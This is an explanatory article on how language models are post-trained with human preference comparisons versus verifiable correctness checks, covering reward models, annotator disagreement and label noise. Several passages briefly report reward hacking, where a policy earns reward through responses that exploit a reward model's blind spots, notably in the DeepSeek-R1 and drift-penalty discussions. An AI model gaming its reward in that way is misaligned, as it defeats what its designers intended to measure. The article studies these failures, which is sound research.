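# Correct answers and human preferences as training signals for language models

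## What is a preference signal, and what changes when a task has a right answer?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. Given "What is the capital of France?", a model that has only been pretrained may continue the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further, in a series of stages called post-training, to answer requests well. This training requires information about which responses are good. A preference signal provides this information by marking one response as better than another. People can supply the signal by comparing responses, and a program can also supply it when a task has a right answer, by checking which responses are correct.

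A school mathematics competition might open by asking how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. One response starts with the 999 candidates, subtracts the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5, adds back the 99 multiples of 10 that were subtracted twice, and gets 400. Another fails to add them back and gets 301. In a different kind of request, someone might ask for advice after missing a close friend's birthday dinner, because the friend has stopped replying to messages. One response recommends phoning today, apologising without excuses and proposing a new date. Another recommends waiting a few days and then writing a letter, and asks whether the quarrel was really about the dinner.

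Labelling the better response to the mathematics problem is easy. Anyone who knows that the answer is 400 can do it without reading the working, and two people who disagree can settle the matter by counting. With the quarrel, two readers could know everything about the friendship and still disagree about which advice is better. One may favour the phone call because it is concrete, and another the letter because the friend may want some distance. Giving such advice is an open-ended task, meaning one with many acceptable responses and no reference answer that settles which is best. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model. The question of which poem is better has no reference answer, while the question of who is president of the United States does.

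### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label that marks the better one. The person who labels them is called an annotator. An annotator who picks the phone call over the letter gives ordinal feedback, which ranks the responses but doesn't show how far apart they are. Scoring each response out of five would give cardinal feedback. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that developers mostly train on ordinal feedback and keep ratings as supplementary data. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic's annotators graded the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the company reduced each grade to a choice between the two responses before training.

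Preference pairs cover only the responses that somebody has compared, while a model in training produces new ones all the time. So developers use the pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

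P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the phone-call advice a score of 2 and the letter a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 of every hundred judgements on this pair will favour the phone call. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to another score. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap in points predicting how often one player beats another.

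Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which is the quantity training is designed to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose the phone call, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the letter, the loss is 1.31, and the scores move further. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability can't exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores. They did this because people still make some mistakes when the better option is obvious, whereas under the original formula such mistakes would almost disappear.

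### Training with a reward model, and training with a check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became standard, in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
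2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in all. A ranking of four yields 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team trained a reward model on these.
3. The model from step 1 answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

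The model under training in step 3 is the policy. Its objective has a second part besides the score, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. Without that penalty the policy tends to find odd responses that score well only because the reward model has never seen anything like them. (A later algorithm, DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly.)

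Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes less than one might expect. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, who coined the term, kept the objective of RLHF, drift penalty included, and swapped the reward model for a verifier, a program or model that decides whether a response is correct. On the counting problem the verifier extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference answer, 400. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The response that arrives at 301 gets nothing, however clearly it sets out its working. (The Tülu 3 runs in fact paid 10 for a correct answer, a figure the team settled on in pilot experiments. The usual convention is 1.)

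A verifier scores each response by itself, so two correct solutions both get 1 and two wrong ones both get 0. A preference label only records which of two responses was preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just better than the other one, not correct, and that both may be wrong. Developers can therefore turn a verifier's verdicts into preference pairs by pairing a right answer with a wrong one, but they cannot recover the verdicts from the pairs.

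RLVR also needs neither an annotator nor a learned score, which cuts costs considerably. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time, almost for free. The guide recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, but says that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness, where learned rewards are worth using.

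### What can serve as a verifier

The simplest verifier matches answers. Developers ask the model to put its final answer in a box or after a fixed phrase, and a few lines of code extract it and compare it with the reference answer. For programs, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known outputs. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function, which must return 0 for input 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit. Code can also check instructions about form, such as a request to start each sentence with the letter g. Lambert and colleagues did this with a small function for each type of constraint.

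A mathematical proof has no final number to match, so it needs a stronger check. A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if each step follows by the rules from what came before. Some other correct answers can be written in too many ways for exact matching, such as "one half" and "0.5", or a sentence naming the cause of a chemical reaction. For these, developers can have a language model decide whether the response agrees with the reference, so the training signal again depends on a learned judge.

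Only some of these verifiers use a stored right answer. Thousands of different programs can pass the same tests, and a proof checker doesn't need a reference proof. Lambert recalls that the Tülu 3 team first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but changed "ground truth" to "verifiable" because a task can be checkable without having a single true answer on file. Any verifier can err by accepting a wrong response (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative).

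### A short history

Learning from comparisons came first. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions of every kind with InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the responses of its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same recipe. Researchers were also training language models on correct answers by 2022, but the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) dates from Tülu 3 in November 2024, and the method became famous in January 2025 with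 DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Today's pipelines use both signals. The Lambert textbook, in its edition of November 2026, describes several developers that use reinforcement learning heavily to train separate specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then merge their skills into one model.

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both signals. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that a first model, rewarded only for correct answers and proper format, reasoned well but was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese, and did poorly at writing. For the final model, the company therefore kept rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic prompts but used reward models for general prompts. It used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without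 achieving what its designers wanted the reward to measure.

Keeping the two signals on separate prompts is probably wise. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's score to the verifier's reward on grade-school math problems, the results were noisier and worse than with the verifier alone.

### Truth, preference and the record

What is true, what people prefer and what the training signal records can differ, though discussions of these methods often conflate them. In the counting problem, the correct answer is 400. A reader might prefer the response that says 301 if it is friendlier and the reader does not check the answer. The signal is 1 or 0, depending on what the program finds in the box. A response that guesses 400 gets the same 1 as one that derives it, and a response that derives 400 but writes it outside the box may get 0.

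The gap between preference and record is wider in the case of the quarrel. Presumably the preference that should count is that of the person who missed the dinner. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had not written the prompts and could misread what a user wanted. They describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the annotators and the researchers. The recorded preference also depends on the instructions. The team told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what the team really cared about. The same person could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways on the two occasions without being inconsistent.

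Some judgements are left out of the training data. Christiano and colleagues excluded every pair that a person marked as impossible to compare. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the "human preferences" used to train the helpfulness reward model were labels from another of the company's language models, DeepSeek-V3. It judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the team kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap in the average score. This removed the close calls, where taste differs most. The remaining judgements are reduced to one number, which, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen.

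### Requests that are both at once

Many requests combine requirements that can be checked with others that depend on judgement. Suppose a beginner asks for an explanation of why there are infinitely many prime numbers. The argument has to be valid, and a proof checker could confirm a formal version of it. But it takes judgement to decide whether to start with an example, how much algebra to assume and when to stop, and a beginner can learn much more from one correct explanation than from another. Similarly, code can check that every sentence in the goldfish poem starts with g, but not whether the poem is good.

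A pipeline that sorts prompts into checkable and general, as DeepSeek's did, has to put the beginner's request in one of those groups. If it treats the request as a checkable mathematics prompt, it needs a final answer to match, and an explanation has none. Otherwise a reward model scores the explanation, and the score might not reflect a broken step in the proof.

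## Why do people disagree about which open-ended answer is better?

Preference datasets usually give only one label per pair of responses, which hides how often annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements for two datasets built mainly on real users' requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the ratings of two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

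A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Percentages like these are hard to compare across studies, because annotators agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

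κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in their usual proportions. Suppose two annotators each choose the first response half the time and agree on 70% of pairs. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. For graded labels, researchers often use a weighted version of kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings four points apart count sixteen times as much as ratings one point apart. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On the customary scale, given in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

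Raw agreement percentages can overstate how much annotators' judgments have in common. In *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), professional annotators compared the paper's model, Aya, with two other multilingual models in seven languages. Agreement between annotators, where the study measured it, ranged from 65% to 77%. But the annotators preferred Aya 77% of the time on average, and two people who each picked Aya at random that often would both pick it in 59% of cases.

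Full agreement is rarer still. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected five people's judgements on each of some 30,000 conversational replies, in a dataset called UPHELD. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33. Unanimity among five is a demanding standard. If each person independently gives the usual answer 76% of the time, all five will do so only 25% of the time. The annotators also rated how closely a reply matched a human scriptwriter's in content and style, and whether it was reasonable, rather than choosing the better reply. The researchers considered asking which of two replies was more reasonable, but annotators in a pilot struggled to rank two reasonable replies consistently.

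### What the disagreements are about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified task | A request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server: a self-description in the server's voice, or a working command prompt | 20% | 22% |
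| Length | Whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How two Chinese styles of hot pot differ: a numbered list or a set of headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different pastiches | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | What "Schrödinger's cat" means: with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
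| Refusal for safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically: a statement that there are none, or a list | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum in garbled spelling: a statement that it can't be evaluated, or an attempt | 4% | 4% |
| Compliance against refusal | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government: an apology, or enthusiastic help | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal against refusal | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged: a gentle reframing, or a flat correction | 20% | 0% |
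| Errors | An algorithm for a problem in number theory: one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes instead | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length are the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but many individual annotators may still prefer shorter ones. Underspecified tasks also cause disagreement, because each response may be a good answer to a different interpretation of the request. When someone asks for a PostgreSQL server, the annotator has to guess whether they want a joke or a practice terminal. Similarly, an annotator judging advice about a missed birthday dinner doesn't know how close the friends were or what else they had quarrelled about.

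Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, and that more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. This is plausible, but the method can't quite establish it. The researchers assigned the causes afterwards, and when three of them labelled 50 fresh pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). A careless click on the necklace pair would also look like a disagreement about length.

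### Carelessness, indifference and real differences

One way to separate inconsistency from taste is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. (A switch to "about the same" counted as a change.)

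Inconsistency on this scale could explain a lot of the disagreement between people. Suppose everyone wanted the same thing, but each judgement matched what the person wanted only 80% of the time. A person would then repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two people would agree equally often. That is within the range that Üstün and colleagues found between annotators. The comparison is loose, since ten people is a tiny sample and the two studies used very different pairs. Still, a low agreement rate doesn't by itself show that people want different things.

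A pattern that follows a person from item to item would be better evidence for real differences. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such patterns in two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same. Four annotators labelled every item and explained their choices. On the first task, a classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by one person, it was right 96.4% of the time. The annotators also used the labels differently, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". Random slips would not produce such stable habits. But some of the signal was writing style, such as the length of the explanations, and neither task involved choosing the better of two responses.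 The study therefore shows that annotators have lasting individual habits, but not how much of the disagreement about chatbot responses comes from them.

Some annotators may not prefer either answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often give responses with no genuine preference behind them, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's labels. Better instructions and more care can reduce mistakes, and someone who is indifferent is served equally well by either answer. But people with firm and opposite wishes need different answers, however careful the labelling is.

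### How a single score records a split vote

Suppose 100 annotators read the two pieces of advice about the birthday dinner, and 60 choose the phone call while 40 choose the letter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on all 100 labels pushes the reward model towards that gap, because any other gap would make the recorded choices less probable.

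Two very different groups could have cast this vote. In one, 60 people are certain that a call is right and 40 are certain that it would make matters worse. In the other, all 100 are nearly indifferent, and each has a 60% chance of picking the call. If each person is asked only once, the labels are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.41. But a policy that always recommends calling would badly disappoint 40 people in the divided group, while hardly anyone in the indifferent group would mind. A second round of labelling would distinguish the groups, because people with firm views would nearly always repeat their choice, while indifferent people would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

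Many developers lose even more information because they reduce the labels to a majority vote before training. The 60/40 split then looks the same as if all 100 people had chosen the phone call.

Zhang and colleagues checked how reward models score pairs of responses on which annotators disagree. One model, trained to predict the combined helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one. When annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied. On MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge picked a winner about as often when people were sharply divided (76.0% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When requests were ambiguous, a judge also scored responses that covered several interpretations higher than those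 that asked what the user meant, with averages of 8.48 and 6.94 out of 10.

### Do people agree more when there is a right answer?

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement separately for 11 kinds of task. Sixteen annotators who had passed a screening test judged 1,752 pairs of answers, with four people on each pair. Agreement was how often one annotator's choice matched the most common choice among the other three. Picking at random gave 48.2% agreement overall.

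| Task | Example | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning over numerical data | Working out the rise in sales between two months | 74.3% |
| Extraction | Listing the sizes of ticks from a passage | 73.8% |
| Closed question answering | Finding the first surgical anaesthetic in a passage | 71.9% |
| Fact checking | Naming the most cited AI papers of 2022 | 71.0% |
| Rewriting | Putting a sentence into the active voice | 69.9% |
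| Classification | Saying whether a poem's title sounds childish or mature | 69.8% |
| Generation | Writing a poem about tacos | 66.3% |
| Summarisation | Summarising a passage in one sentence | 63.4% |
| Multi-document synthesis | Judging from reviews whether a restaurant suits a date | 62.8% |
| Brainstorming | Suggesting what to look for in a car | 62.6% |
| Open question answering | Saying whether tomatoes contain MSG | 59.5% |

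Lyu and colleagues conclude that people agree more when answers are easy to verify, though the difference is only about ten points. Agreement averages about 72% on the four tasks they consider easy to verify (numerical reasoning, extraction, closed questions and classification) and about 62% on the four they describe as varying in content, detail and tone.

Annotators also disagree about questions that have correct answers. They agreed least on open question answering, even less than on poems, though it includes factual questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. Agreement was higher on closed question answering, where the passage containing the answer is on the screen. A right answer probably helps people agree only if they can easily find it. Even on numerical reasoning, an annotator differed from the others about a quarter of the time. Some annotators may have miscalculated, but when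 both responses have the right number, they can only choose between them for other reasons.

Comparing different qualities of the same responses avoids some of these complications. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response on five attributes. In the initial collection, kappa was 0.472 for correctness, 0.342 for verbosity and 0.293 for complexity, so annotators agreed more about whether a response was right than about whether it was too long. Coherence had the lowest kappa, 0.169, but this may not mean that annotators disagreed more about it. Most responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every item gets the same label. This happened in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, where annotators agreed 95% of the time but kappa was only moderate.

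*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later Nvidia dataset, seems to contradict this. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. By these figures, people agree almost perfectly in all three categories, and they agree no more when a question has a right answer.

The way the team prepared the data explains this. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, including people with relevant degrees for the science prompts and working software engineers for the code. Three to five of them judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team then discarded any pair for which an annotator had marked both responses as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three judgements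 closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even these were more than two points apart. They calculated kappa on the judgements that remained.

Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. Two clearly prefer the first response and three the second, which is another 60/40 split. The three closest judgements are 2, 2 and 3, so the pair stays in the dataset with a score of 2, and the two judgements favouring the first response are discarded.

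*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports kappa for an earlier dataset at each stage of this kind of filtering. The raw judgements had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgements and dropping widely spread pairs, about 10% of the total, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Both increases came from filtering, without any annotator changing their mind. Since the procedure would raise agreement on any kind of prompt, we can't tell from the nearly identical HelpSteer3 figures whether people originally agreed more about code than about general requests.

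### What developers do about disagreement

Filtering remains attractive because cleaner labels seem to train better reward models. The final HelpSteer2 dataset excludes about half of the annotations collected for it. A reward model trained on the remaining 10,000 or so pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the designated better response. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on an older Anthropic dataset roughly ten times as large, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had a single annotator per response. The datasets also differed in other ways, including the quality of the responses, so the whole gap can't be attributed to filtering. And because every pair in RewardBench has a designated winner, a high score doesn't show how a model handles pairs that people disagree about. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences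 between annotators reflect individual preferences.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each annotator's labels, so that others can study the disagreements, and choosing annotators who reflect the diversity of the people a model is meant to serve.

With individual labels, developers can also train a reward model to predict the spread of opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a bell curve for each response instead of a single score. Comparing two responses then gives a distribution of score differences. The team counted a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the probability of each label to the share of annotators who chose it. In the birthday example, the model would need wide curves if annotators were split into two firm camps, but narrow curves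 with similar means if most were indifferent. The method can distinguish these cases only because the annotators recorded how strong their preferences were.

On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' choices as well as a standard Bradley–Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at finding divided pairs. The team measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair would get a higher divisiveness score than a pair on which people agreed. The standard model scored 0.458 and the new one 0.615, where guessing would give 0.5. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the full range of five-point ratings reached 0.648 but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. These are improvements, but a detector at this level would still miss many divided pairs or flag many others by mistake. The team proposes removing divided pairs from RLHF or treating them differently, but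 did not train a policy that way. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly fine-tunes language-model judges to predict the whole distribution of human preferences.

We can predict that 40% of people want the letter without knowing whether a particular person does. Personal reward models are meant to predict what each person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with criteria for what that user wanted in an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators gave both kinds of response average ratings of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

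Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result at picking the response that met the criteria, scoring 75.94% on lifestyle questions, where guessing would give 50%. It did so without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute its success to an overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. The rejected responses were also rated somewhat less helpful. Five reward models designed for personalisation scored lower, between 49% and 68%. They were at a disadvantage because some of these methods normally learn from several requests by the same person, and the benchmark has only one.

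Adding a user's past questions directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first infer the user's criteria from those questions restored the lost accuracy and often raised it further. When a language-model judge had the actual criteria, its preferences matched the human ratings on 97.5% of pairs. Finding out what someone wants therefore seems harder than judging a response against known wishes.

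Giving a model facts about a person is not enough to make that person prefer its responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred responses written with access to their personal details in 38.7% of comparisons, and responses written without them in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use the details wherever it could, the first figure fell to 34.6% and the second rose to 49.3%. A reward model then learned from other participants' choices when such details help. It predicted 72.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language-model judge without that training. This test used only the 291 pairs on which participants had a strong preference, so it too left out the close comparisons.

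## Why is a correctness label a cleaner training signal than a comparison?

A program that checks the counting problem returns 1 for the answer 400 every time it runs. People often choose differently when they judge the same pair again, so their comparisons reflect some passing inattention as well as their taste.

The program's verdict also doesn't depend on who is judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students may be much worse off as a result, while the majority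 are only spared a little reading.

The annotators' instructions can be hidden context too. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on the harmlessness labels alone scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of test pairs, while the model trained on both halves did so in 25.1%.

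A reward of 1 means "correct" on every prompt, but a reward model's score is meaningful only when compared with its scores for other responses to the same prompt. If advice about a birthday dinner scores 3 and a poem about a goldfish scores 2, we can't conclude that the advice is better as advice than the poem is as a poem.

Finally, a program can check new responses as fast as the policy writes them. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) consider having people judge every response instead. The workload would grow with the length of training, and training would have to stop at every step to wait for labels. A reward model avoids the wait but is less reliable on unfamiliar responses. Wang, Liu and Jin propose asking people about a response only when the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about it. The number of questions then depends on how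 complex the reward is, not on how long training lasts.

### How many noisy comparisons equal a clean one?

Suppose there is a true ranking, and each annotator's choice matches it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying this out gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². This is useful because researchers can measure a directly, but not p.

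If each vote for the truly better response counts as +1 and each vote against it as −1, the average vote is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. After n votes, the total is around n(2p − 1), though chance shifts it up or down by an amount on the order of √n. The votes reliably identify the better response only when n(2p − 1) is several times larger than √n. The number of votes needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)², which equals 1/(2a − 1).

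At an agreement rate of 67.4%, near the lower end of the range Üstün and colleagues found, 2a − 1 is 0.348, p is about 0.80, and the factor 1/(2a − 1) is about 2.9. A developer would need about 29,000 of these comparisons to learn as much as from 10,000 noiseless ones. The factor falls to 2.2 at 73% agreement and rises to 10 at 55%.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved a result of this kind for yes-or-no tasks done by many anonymous workers for small payments. The number of workers needed per task is proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate the employer will accept and q is the average of (2p − 1)² across workers. When everyone is equally reliable, this matches the arithmetic above. When reliability varies, agreement rates overstate the number of workers needed. If half the workers are always right and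 half answer at random, two workers agree 62.5% of the time, which suggests a factor of 4. But q is 0.5, so the true factor is 2. A good algorithm can compare workers' answers to identify the careful ones and give their votes more weight.

The same factor appears in training on preference pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate ε of randomly flipped labels. For a simplified class of policies, they proved that the gap in reward between the trained policy and the best one is at most of the order of

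(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n)

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. Since ε is 1 − p, the first term is 1/(2p − 1), and keeping the bound fixed requires n to grow as 1/(2p − 1)² again. Their correction takes (1 − ε) times the usual loss, subtracts ε times the loss for the reversed label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. On average this gives the loss that clean labels would have given. It removes the bias, but the developer still has to pay for the noise with more data.

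Noisy preference labels may do less harm in practice than expected. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models tolerate a good deal of random label flipping before their accuracy suffers. This makes sense because random flips pull predicted probabilities towards 50% without changing which response is predicted to be better. The models became less confident, which helped on one dataset, where flipping 30% of labels reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

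A single value of p is also unrealistic. The simulated annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and these mistakes do less harm. But in controlled simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons gave worse and more variable results, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that ordinary DPO got significantly worse at high noise rates.

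### When there is no true ranking

All of this assumes that annotators are trying to find the same answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the alternative, in which each annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of a population. More labels then give a better estimate of what share of people prefer each response, but they don't show which response is correct. If 60% of people favour phoning the friend and 40% favour the letter, a sample of 100 people will typically come within about 5 percentage points of the true share, and a sample of 10,000 within about half a point.

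Karger and colleagues note that one could define the truth as whatever most people would say. The noise calculation then applies again, but the developer needs many more labels. With a 60/40 split, two people agree 52% of the time, so the factor is 1/0.04, or 25. Even with all those labels, the developer learns only what the majority wants, and 40% of people still prefer the other response.

It isn't even certain that the reward model will side with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for every option ranked below it. With pairwise data, the Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the reward model can assign any scores it needs to. We can see why it holds from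 the training loss, which is lowest when the wins predicted for each response A equal its actual wins:

Σ_B 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = Σ_B P(A preferred to B)

The left side increases with r_A, so a response with more wins overall must get a higher score.

This can go against the majority when there is a third piece of advice, such as having a mutual friend pass on an apology. Suppose 60 people rank the call first, the letter second and the mutual friend last. The other 40 rank the letter first, the mutual friend second and the call last.

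| Advice | Wins against the call | Wins against the letter | Wins against the mutual friend | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Letter | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Mutual friend | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The letter gets the highest score, although most people prefer the call to it. If the data didn't include the mutual friend, the call would score highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also benefit from misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who like the call pretended to prefer the mutual friend to the letter, the call would win.

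The letter may be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last. That depends on how much the 60 people would mind getting the letter and how much the 40 would mind getting the call, which rankings don't record.

### Better, but by how much?

The same gap in the data causes problems when only one person's preferences count. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A is far better.

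They use this idea to prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from ordinal feedback. Two developers could agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would supply identical labels, so any algorithm would give them the same model, which could be the wrong one for one of them.

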